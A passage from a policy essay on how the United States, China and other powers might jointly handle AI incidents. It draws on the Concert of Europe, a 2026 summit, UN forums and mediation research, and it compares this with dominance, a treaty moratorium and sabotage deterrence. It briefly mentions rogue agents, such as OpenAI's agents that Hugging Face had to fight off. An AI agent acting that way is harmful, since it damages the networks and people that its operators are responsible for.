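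Where no reserve is possible, the powers could hand over parts of the work early or exchange them in stages. The Six-Party agreement, for example, exchanged a small delivery of oil for the shutdown and much more for later steps. In AI, before any incident, each government could give the other tools for recognising its laboratories' agents. Stages are less suitable during a fast crisis because each exchange takes time. Keeping crisis duties out of trade bargaining would also help, but this will be difficult while the AI dialogue takes place under the trade consultations.

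### When duties become spheres of influence

In August 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea at the 38th parallel so that each could accept the surrender of Japanese troops in its half. They intended the line to be temporary. By 1948 there were two Korean states, which went to war in 1950. A practical division of labour became a border because each power stayed in its area and put its allies in charge.

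AI could follow a milder version of this path. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. It will have 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

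The powers could divide incidents by region, with Washington handling those in its partners' territory and Beijing handling those in the territory of the new organisation's members. This would make it clear whom to call and keep two rival teams from getting in each other's way on the same network. But an agent can move between regions in seconds, and the engineers who understand it will be wherever its developer is. Indonesia might have to accept Chinese engineers in its banks' networks even if the fault lay in an American model, and might afterwards depend on them for repairs.

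It makes more sense to divide the work by task. Two further safeguards can be taken from the joint mission in Syria, a formal request and an end date. One government at the OPCW's workshop stressed that it had offered help only after the UN Secretary-General formally asked, and the mission closed after 12 months. For AI, the affected country could make the request itself and choose among the offers. Foreign engineers would lose access to its systems on a fixed date unless it asked them to stay.

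### When nobody does the job

When several governments share a task, each can assume that another is handling part of it. The countries that sent ships to collect Syria's chemicals expected the joint mission to plan and coordinate the voyage, while the mission's officials thought this was the countries' responsibility. The participants coped by holding planning meetings in Stuttgart and Moscow, but at their workshop they complained that the capitals had no reliable way to coordinate. They recommended agreeing on a "plan for planning" at the outset and setting up a central cell to manage operations at sea.

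An equivalent for AI would name one coordinator for each incident, probably the government that can reach the developer, and a deputy in case that government is under suspicion. Regular exercises would show which tasks nobody had taken. The powers could also agree that, by default, whoever first notices an undone task does it until someone else takes over. Outside experts could fill some of the gaps in testing. Participants in Tabassi and colleagues' discussion broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluators as well as government institutes.

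A default rule will not work if the volunteer might have to pay for whatever goes wrong. A hurried repair could, for example, shut down a foreign hospital's computers. None of the countries helping in Syria would accept unlimited liability, and the UN and the OPCW held that the risk lay with those countries or with Syria. The UN Secretary-General had offered to set up a trust fund for insurance if asked, but the participants never used this option. A separate fund for destroying the chemicals had received just over €50 million by September 2015. A similar fund for AI incidents would need to exist beforehand, since governments are unlikely to agree on who pays while the damage is still spreading.

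## Choosing which powers take part

The United States and Russia negotiated the plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons between themselves, and about ten countries then carried it out. Governments could handle an AI crisis similarly, with a small group making decisions and a larger one carrying them out. The small group could be the United States and China, those two and Russia, or a concert of about six great powers that would consult regularly and settle disputes by informal agreement. Alternatively, every state could take part in the decisions.

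The judgements in the table are inferred from the distribution of AI resources and from the cases that follow.

| Membership | Speed | Control of the technology | Acceptance by those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Fast, unless they stop talking | About four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022, and almost all leading models | Low, especially among American allies |
| Those two and Russia | A little slower | Hardly more AI, but about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons | Lower still in Europe while the war in Ukraine lasts |
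| A concert of about six | Slower again | Could add chipmaking machines and memory, depending on the six | Better, but more than 180 states have no seat |
| All states | Very slow if everyone must agree | Complete on paper | Nobody is left out, though the majority may not get its way |

Large groups are slow mainly because more governments have to agree. If each has a 95% chance of accepting a joint step and they decide independently, two will agree 90% of the time, three 86% and six 74%. The chance that all 128 parties to the UN convention that covers autonomous weapons will agree is about 1 in 700. Real governments often follow their allies, so the real odds in large forums are better, but any member can still delay the rest.

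This matters less for warnings, which a government can issue without anyone's consent. It could alert 100 other governments as quickly as one, although sharing technical details with more recipients increases the risk of a leak.

### The Concert of Europe

The best-known great-power group, the Concert of Europe, began after the defeat of Napoleon. In November 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised to meet at intervals to discuss their common interests, and in 1818 they admitted France, their former enemy. The Concert had no headquarters, charter or voting rules. When a crisis arose, ministers or ambassadors met, and no power was supposed to take territory without the others' consent.

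The Belgian revolt of 1830, which could have started a European war but did not, shows how this worked. In August the Belgians rose against their Dutch king. Many in France wanted to annex the country, while Russia was inclined to help the king. The five powers' ambassadors met in London that November, and by January they had agreed that Belgium should be independent and neutral and that none of them would seek any advantage there. When the Belgians then offered their throne to a son of the French king, his father turned it down because Britain objected.

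Belgium itself fared less well, because the final treaty of 1839 required it to give up large parts of Limburg and Luxembourg, most of which it had governed since the revolt.

The powers disagreed early about the purpose of their cooperation. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to put down revolutions in other countries, which Britain rejected. The powers stopped holding regular congresses after 1822 but still met to deal with crises.

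The arrangement broke down over the Ottoman Empire. Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces in July 1853, and diplomats of the other four powers drafted a compromise in Vienna. The tsar accepted it, but the Ottoman government, which had no seat in the Concert and had not helped to write the text, demanded changes. Then a newspaper published an interpretation in which Russia claimed far more than the drafters had intended, and Britain and France abandoned the compromise. By March 1854 they were at war with Russia. The powers had tried to settle a dispute without one of the parties to it, using a text that they understood differently. The American and Chinese texts on an AI channel partly share the problem of unclear wording, since one refers to "SI incidents" and the other to "AI incidents".

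Great powers revived the habit of conferring several times, and an ambassadors' conference in London kept the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 from spreading. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary proposed another conference, but no rule required Germany to attend, and it declined.

Historians disagree about how much the Concert achieved. Paul Schroeder, in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), credits the powers with learning new rules of restraint. Korina Kagan, in *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997), studied their conduct towards the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and found that they mostly pursued their own interests. Robert Jervis pointed out in 1985 that concerts have formed only after large wars against a state that tried to dominate the rest, when the winners were tired and used to working together. If he is right, the prospects for a concert today are poor,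 because the United States and China are not emerging from such a war. Fear of an AI disaster might give them some of the same motivation to cooperate, but so far neither government has acted as if it were that afraid.

### Haass and Kupchan's proposal

Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Charles Kupchan, a professor at Georgetown University, proposed a modern version in *The New Concert of Powers* (2021). It would have six members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Together they accounted for about 70% of the world's economic output and military spending.

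The rules follow the original Concert quite closely:

- Members consult but do not vote, and nobody has a formal veto.
- Decisions and operations stay with the United Nations and other existing bodies.
- Senior diplomats from each member work at a permanent headquarters, so discussion continues between summits.
- The African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization of American States keep delegations there.
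- Members try to uphold existing borders, and can still act alone if they think their vital interests require it.

Haass and Kupchan wanted a place for frank private talk. They thought meetings such as the G20 spent too much time wording bland communiqués. They also wanted members to work on longer-term problems, including norms for cyberspace.

Foreign Affairs, which had published the article, printed replies that May under the title *The Case Against a New Concert of Powers*. They were written by Nicu Popescu, who became Moldova's foreign minister a few months later, and by Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford, who study the G20. Critics of the proposal have mainly objected that larger states would again decide the future of small ones, that authoritarian members would enjoy the status without accepting the restraint, and that the G20 already brings the same powers together, along with many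 that the concert would leave out.

By Haass and Kupchan's reasoning, great powers already have more influence than others, and regular consultation might make them use it more carefully. A group limited to democracies could not prevent a war with Russia or China, and a body of 20 is too large for the kind of conversation they had in mind.

Eleven months after the article appeared, Russia invaded Ukraine, breaking the rule about borders. This badly damaged the proposal but did not quite refute it. A defender can say that a concert exists to deal with rivals and that the six powers had never formed one. But the invasion showed that a member could break the main rule and leave the others to choose between expelling it, which would end the concert as designed, and carrying on as before.

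For AI, the list has a more practical fault, since Haass and Kupchan chose the members for their general weight in world affairs. The six include the EU, where ASML makes lithography machines, and Japan, which makes other chipmaking equipment. But they leave out South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Britain, whose AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers of frontier models. They also include Russia, which has no leading model. A group chosen for AI might instead consist of the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain. That group would suit an incident involving chips or models, but China would probably refuse to join because the other five members are allied or closely linked to each other.

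Taiwan is harder still to include, because it makes almost every leading AI chip but Beijing would not join a group that admitted it as a state. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) got around this in 1991 by admitting Taiwan as an economy, under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI group could do the same, or deal with the chipmaker TSMC as a company.

### The Shenzhen summit

The three-power option had a public trial on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had sat down together. Cole reported in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) that they talked for about 90 minutes, half an hour longer than planned. Trump called it "bigger than Yalta", referring to the meeting in February 1945 where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of postwar Europe's future.

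The full text of what they agreed is short. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) it comes to an introduction and four points:

1. The three committed themselves to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum.
3. They agreed that state officials' immunities are of "paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
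4. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin does not mention AI, Ukraine, Iran or Taiwan. The leaders set no date for the nuclear dialogue and named nobody to run it. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, was more positive, speaking of a "new paradigm" and saying that officials from the three countries would keep coordinating.

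The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it, as Croucher (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

That sentence makes the silence on AI more surprising. The three presidents reaffirmed a nuclear principle on the same day that two of them agreed to keep humans involved in military AI. Russia is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that has not promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and one more line would have filled that gap with little disadvantage to anyone. Perhaps Putin refused, or perhaps nobody suggested it. The promised nuclear dialogue would be an obvious place to seek that commitment.

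Ukraine's leaders were relieved. Its foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, wrote that the summit had not been the "Yalta of Putin's dreams" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). President Zelenskyy gave some of the credit to Beijing, which he thought had refused to take part in redrawing borders. He also linked a Russian attack with 111 missiles soon after the summit to Putin's disappointment, as NV reported in *'No Yalta-2'* (2026). NV also cites Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that the Americans had removed a section on Ukraine because it was badly worded.

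American allies were less relaxed. More than 40 European leaders met Zelenskyy and Trump's envoys in Berlin on the same day, and Trump told them by phone that he had raised the war with Xi and Putin (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace" (Euronews, *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi*, 2026).

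A senior Japanese official told Reuters that Japan had no choice but to live by its own strength as a middle power. AsiaOne's *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves* (2026) reports that Japan and Canada had both been looking for other partners. Canada had finished trade talks with the Philippines and extended a tariff deal with China. Japan's relations with Beijing are at their worst in years, so it could not make a similar deal with China and turned to Southeast Asia and South Korea.

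Renshaw and Hunnicutt found that smaller countries worried the three would disregard their interests. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told them, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." IANS's *Trump-Putin-Xi summit reflects reluctance to acknowledge shifting global power dynamics* (2026), from New Delhi, carried a report that faulted the three for not recognising how power has shifted. India has reason to care because it is on Haass and Kupchan's list but was not included in the summit at the villa.

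Kim (2026), in *Historic Xi-Trump-Putin summit reveals an unsettling truth about great power diplomacy*, concludes that the leaders showed little willingness to deal with the conflicts that threaten stability. That seems fair, since they agreed where it was easy to do so, and China avoided the three-way nuclear negotiations that Trump had wanted. They also alarmed the countries left out, though they decided nothing that would justify this reaction.

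The three-power group's first meeting, which Trump had called to discuss nuclear weapons, gives little reason to put AI on the group's agenda, though it would be unfair to judge the group by that meeting alone. Russia has something to contribute when a false warning could lead to a nuclear launch, or when an AI-enabled attack comes from its territory. On most other AI incidents, it would be a third government to persuade, and it would want concessions on other issues in return.

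### Forums open to every state

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss such findings, and the Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

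The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance give every state a voice, which no great-power group can do. But the panel may not prescribe policy, and both bodies' mandates exclude military AI, so neither could deal with a collision between military drones. They also lack the support of the United States, the leading AI power. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

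The panel could still be useful in a crisis. If Washington and Beijing gave different accounts of an incident, a third country might believe 40 scientists chosen by the whole Assembly more readily than either government. The scientists would have to work much faster than an annual report requires, and they would need the developer's records.

China's own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), grew from the 29 countries that signed its founding agreement in July 2026 to 37 by August (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). A council makes the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. WAICO will focus on training people, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. It is still at an early stage, since China became the first country to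 ratify the agreement in November (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026).

Any state may join, but most of the 37 members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The United States, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU countries are not members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but adds that most have limited technical abilities. It leaves open whether they will shape the rules or adopt Chinese standards.

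Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes that includes the United States and Britain. If the two camps stopped speaking during an incident, Kenya would be an unlikely but possible go-between.

WAICO could help with the weakest-link tasks, such as installing a repair in 37 countries, because many of its members would take Chinese advice more readily than American advice. But its published priorities do not mention incidents or warnings.

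### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, they agreed that experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. The parties will decide later whether it should be legally binding.

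Most participants in the UN arms conference on autonomous weapons wanted a stronger outcome. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it, as Jurist reports in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

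Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. The majority had originally proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

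Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations on a binding text. Both views are reasonable, since the parties have moved from discussing a text to drafting one, but two governments can still stop it from becoming law.

Great powers therefore still constrain small states in an open forum. Consensus gives each of the 128 parties a veto, but a large military power can use its veto with much less fear of the consequences than a small state can. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to look elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, when they went outside the same convention and wrote their own treaty. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and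 China did not. The landmine treaty was still worth having without them, but a treaty on AI crises would be of little use without the United States and China.

### A place for AI companies

None of these groups would be the first to hear about most AI incidents. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to fight off OpenAI's agents. The NSA learned about AI companies' progress on encryption from the companies themselves. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so they may also be the only ones able to switch a system off.

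Giving companies a full seat would be a mistake. A company has commercial reasons to play down its own failures and dwell on a competitor's. Nobody elected its managers, and a Chinese minister would probably see an American company at the table as a second American vote, just as American officials would suspect a Chinese company.

Aviation offers a better model. When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened leads the investigation under international rules, and the country that designed the aircraft may send a representative, who can bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American government investigators took part with technical help from Boeing and the engine maker. The engineers contributed what they knew but had no say in the conclusions. The system has limits, as China published no final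 report in the next three years. But it worked when the two governments agreed on very little. For an AI incident, the harmed country could lead and the developer's government could bring the laboratory's engineers.

Companies could also warn each other directly. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear plant operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members inspect each other's plants and share accident reports in confidence. It has kept engineers in rival countries in touch through several periods of bad relations between their governments, though it did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, arranged for its members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but those members were all American.

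A direct line between companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba might be faster than any government channel. The US government would worry about what else the companies shared over it, and the Chinese government might not let its companies use it freely. The two governments could let the companies send each other a fixed emergency form that identifies the agent and explains how to block it, with a copy to both governments.

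### Whom great-power management serves

The objection to all the small groups is that their members will put their own interests first. The Shenzhen declaration supports this objection, because its third point protects state officials from international courts and Putin has been under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant since 2023. On AI, two leading powers might agree to warn each other immediately but other countries only when convenient, or to keep quiet about a software flaw that both were using to spy on third countries. They might also define a serious incident by the damage to their own territory, which would exclude the failure of a hospital system in Indonesia.

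The Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885 is a worse example than Belgium's lost provinces. Fourteen governments set rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued against similar exclusion in AI at WAICO's launch, saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern it (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

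Defenders of small groups reply that a few governments have to start an agreement before others can join it. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere began with three governments, and more than 100 had signed by the following April. If the three had waited for every government to agree, fallout would probably have kept accumulating for years.

But China and France did not join the treaty. China denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly, tested its first bomb in October 1964, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. A power that has no part in writing a rule and expects to lose by it may keep doing what the rule forbids.

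Joining later also does not make newcomers equal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow largely drafted, allows only five of its roughly 190 parties to keep nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent members since 1945. The Concert of Europe did better. Its founders admitted France within three years because they saw that they could not manage Europe without it.

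The reply is therefore convincing for warnings, where the founders lose nothing if others join, but not for anything that gives them a lasting privilege. Washington and Beijing could start an incident channel alone, since they control most of the technology, and publish the message format so that other countries can use it. They could promise that any country whose networks are affected will get a warning at the same time as the rival power. Russia could join for nuclear alarms, and chipmaking countries could join for tracing hardware.

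The first agreement needs to include the terms on which other states can join. A founder that only promises to consider new members later has little reason to do so once the channel works. An excluded state could reasonably treat such a promise as a refusal and turn to other partners, as Canada and Japan are already doing in trade.

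## Comparing the proposal with dominance, deterrence and binding limits

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be the wrong priority, even if every other country could join it. Many American officials would rather win the AI race. Some strategists want the powers to restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage, and some researchers want a treaty banning the most dangerous work.

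### Managing risk from the lead

A country that is far ahead in AI has time to be careful. If its nearest rival needs a year to catch up, the leader can spend months testing a new system and still come first. It can also find software flaws before its rivals do and repair its own networks. The race models described earlier support part of this argument, since in them a leader with a wide margin can choose more safety without losing.

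Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips, then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Bessent made a more defensive case in November 2026. According to AsiaOne, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

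Chip export controls are the main tool. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. Chinese companies had got round the controls by renting better chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule against this that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil need American licences for advanced chips because Washington sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up in China.

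The main objection to seeking dominance is that a rival will act before it loses. A government project to build a decisive AI system would need a huge data centre that satellites could see and missiles could hit. An eight-month lead over China also does little to relieve the time pressure on an American laboratory whose closest competitor is American and a few weeks behind. To use the lead for safety, Washington would have to slow all its companies together. When it asked them to pause their work on encryption in 2026, it was unclear whether all of them did.

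Advocates of dominance reply that a close race would be worse, because both sides would rush. They can also argue that Beijing may bargain more seriously if it is behind. Both points are plausible, but they support having a lead more than trying to make it permanent, which is more likely to provoke an attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using that danger of attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let another build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it and kept control could dominate its rivals, while one that lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project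 before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has little reason to begin.

They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The attacks would go up a ladder:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
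4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies and hackers could still get in. MAIM needs no long treaty negotiations, but the powers do have to maintain it. They should explain the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

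This form of deterrence risks escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missiles. Better computer security would therefore make this form of deterrence more dangerous, even though it would help with almost every other danger in AI.

A second difficulty concerns timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. In the nuclear case, let *V* be the value of victory, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of attacking and *π* the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. Attacking pays only if

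*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, victory must be worth more than about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is 10%. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the peace because they make a successful strike less likely. In the model, AGI has no equivalent safeguard. Holding back is not safe because the other side can no longer retaliate once the leader has succeeded, and it also suffers if the leader loses control.

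MAIM partly escapes this problem because the sabotage comes before the race is over, but it depends on knowing how close the rival is. A government may act too early and attack an ordinary training run, or wait until there is nothing left to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage, but covert sabotage is a weak deterrent if the victim blames its own engineers, because it then learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

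They see the standoff as a way to delay superintelligence while governments work out inspections, not as an arrangement that will last for decades. This claim is more modest and more defensible than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

### A treaty to halt dangerous development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Tens of thousands of people signed a more general call for a prohibition in late 2025.

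The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Free |

The upper limit on training, 10²⁴ operations, is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. People could go on using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach the training limit.

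The United States and China would be the first members of a council that runs the agreement, and each could independently check the other's compliance. If a country refused to stop, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want exactly the capabilities such a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating and carry on in secret. Scher and colleagues agree that trust is lacking, so they built their draft around verification. Verification is easier because chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a frontier model needs thousands. But inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of how many were smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for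 more than 80,000 groups of 16.

Better algorithms are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one at the banned threshold in just over four years, or in about two and a half if the fall were sixfold. The draft therefore bans some research too, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spying to enforce the ban. This enforcement is practical while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research, but becomes less so as AI systems do more of it.

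Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would also lose its lead under the draft. They think both governments would agree to it if they understood the danger, and they describe a staged version that begins with confidence-building. Washington has shown no interest in the later stages. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

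The treaty and MAIM have more in common than their advocates' disagreements suggest. Both would use inspections to identify dangerous projects, and both allow attacks on projects that are not halted. The main difference is whether the rules should come before the threats.

### The four approaches side by side

The judgements below are inferred from these arguments and from the experience of earlier agreements.

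| | Dominance | Sabotage deterrence | Treaty limits | Crisis management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How soon it could work** | Controls already exist, but a secure lead may take years or never come | The means exist now, but not the shared understanding | Years, unless a shock speeds it up | Months for a basic line, longer for shared tasks |
| **Trust needed** | Almost none between rivals, some among allies | Little, but each side must believe the other's threats | Little at first if inspections work | Enough to believe some warnings |
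| **Verification needed** | Checks on where chips go | Good intelligence on a rival's projects | Extensive checks on chips and research | Modest checks on each incident |
| **Dangers it covers best** | A rival's military or cyber advantage | A bid for superintelligence | Loss of control over future systems | Accidents, misreadings and cross-border damage |
| **Dangers it mostly misses** | The leader's own accidents | Incidents with ordinary models | Misuse of existing models | Slow harm, and disasters too fast to contain |
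| **How it fails** | The rival catches up or attacks first | Sabotage leads to war, or comes too late | Secret projects, or a government leaves | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the message |

The choice depends largely on which danger seems most urgent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks superintelligence is close should regard a hotline as a minor precaution. But if the greater worry is that a cyberattack could be misread within the next year, the hotline should come first, because no treaty will be ready by then.

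### What the record of past crises shows

The best statistical evidence on crisis management comes from Brecher and Wilkenfeld's International Crisis Behavior dataset, which covers roughly 500 crises since 1918. Most of the relevant studies are about mediation, in which a third party helps the rivals settle.

In *Mediating International Crises* (2003), Wilkenfeld and colleagues compared crises with and without a mediator, and ran negotiation experiments with volunteers. Roughly three in ten of the crises had a mediator, and these were more likely to end in a compromise and a formal agreement, especially if the mediator used rewards or threats. A follow-up, *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), found that such pressure was best at producing agreements, but that helping the two sides communicate did more to reduce tension in the long run. This is mildly encouraging for an incident channel,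 which does little except help rivals communicate.

Kyle Beardsley, who worked on the 2006 study, then asked how long the peace lasted. *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) uses the crisis data to estimate the risk of a new crisis at each point after the last one. Mediation reduced the risk at first, but later the risk was higher than without a mediator, particularly if the mediator had applied pressure. Beardsley argues that this happens because the mediator's rewards and threats fade while the original dispute remains. One of his later case studies is Jimmy Carter's 1994 trip to North Korea, which calmed a nuclear crisis and led to an agreement that collapsed in 2002.

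Because the effect changes direction, no single figure for its size means much. These invented numbers show the pattern:

| Yearly risk of a new crisis | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator: 5% throughout | 23% | 54% |
| Mediator: 2% for five years, then 8% | 10% | 61% |

Whether the mediator helped depends on how the rivals use the five quiet years. Rivals in AI could use that time to improve safety methods and inspections, or to build more dangerous systems.

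Selection makes all these results harder to interpret, because mediators do not choose their crises at random. Suppose they take on 60 of 100 hard crises and 20 of 100 easy ones, and reduce the chance of war from 40% to 30% in the hard ones and from 10% to 5% in the easy ones. There would be 19 wars in the 80 mediated crises, or 24%, and 24 wars in the other 120, or 20%. Mediation would look harmful although it helped in both kinds of crisis. Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch argued in 2006 that this selection of harder crises is one reason mediated settlements seem short-lived. The bias could go the other way for hotlines, since governments that agree to set one up may already be keen to avoid war.

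The dataset also leaves out incidents that never became crises, which are the cases where a warning worked best. None of its crises began with an AI agent, and most gave leaders days or weeks to respond. The United States and China have no obvious mediator. The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that communication helps rivals settle, but it does not show how much an AI channel would reduce the risk of war.

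### Would safer crises mean a harder race?

In 1965, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what became known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller war. By the same logic, governments that trusted their channel for handling incidents might deploy AI faster or tolerate more hacking.

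India and Pakistan are the usual example. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore, where the two governments promised to warn each other of missile tests and nuclear accidents. Pakistani troops were already preparing to cross the line dividing Kashmir, or had begun to, and that summer the two countries fought over the heights near Kargil. About 1,000 soldiers died, by the two sides' own counts. The Lahore promises did nothing to prevent the war, though they did not cause it either, because the plan came first. The war stayed small partly because India kept its forces on its own side of the line.

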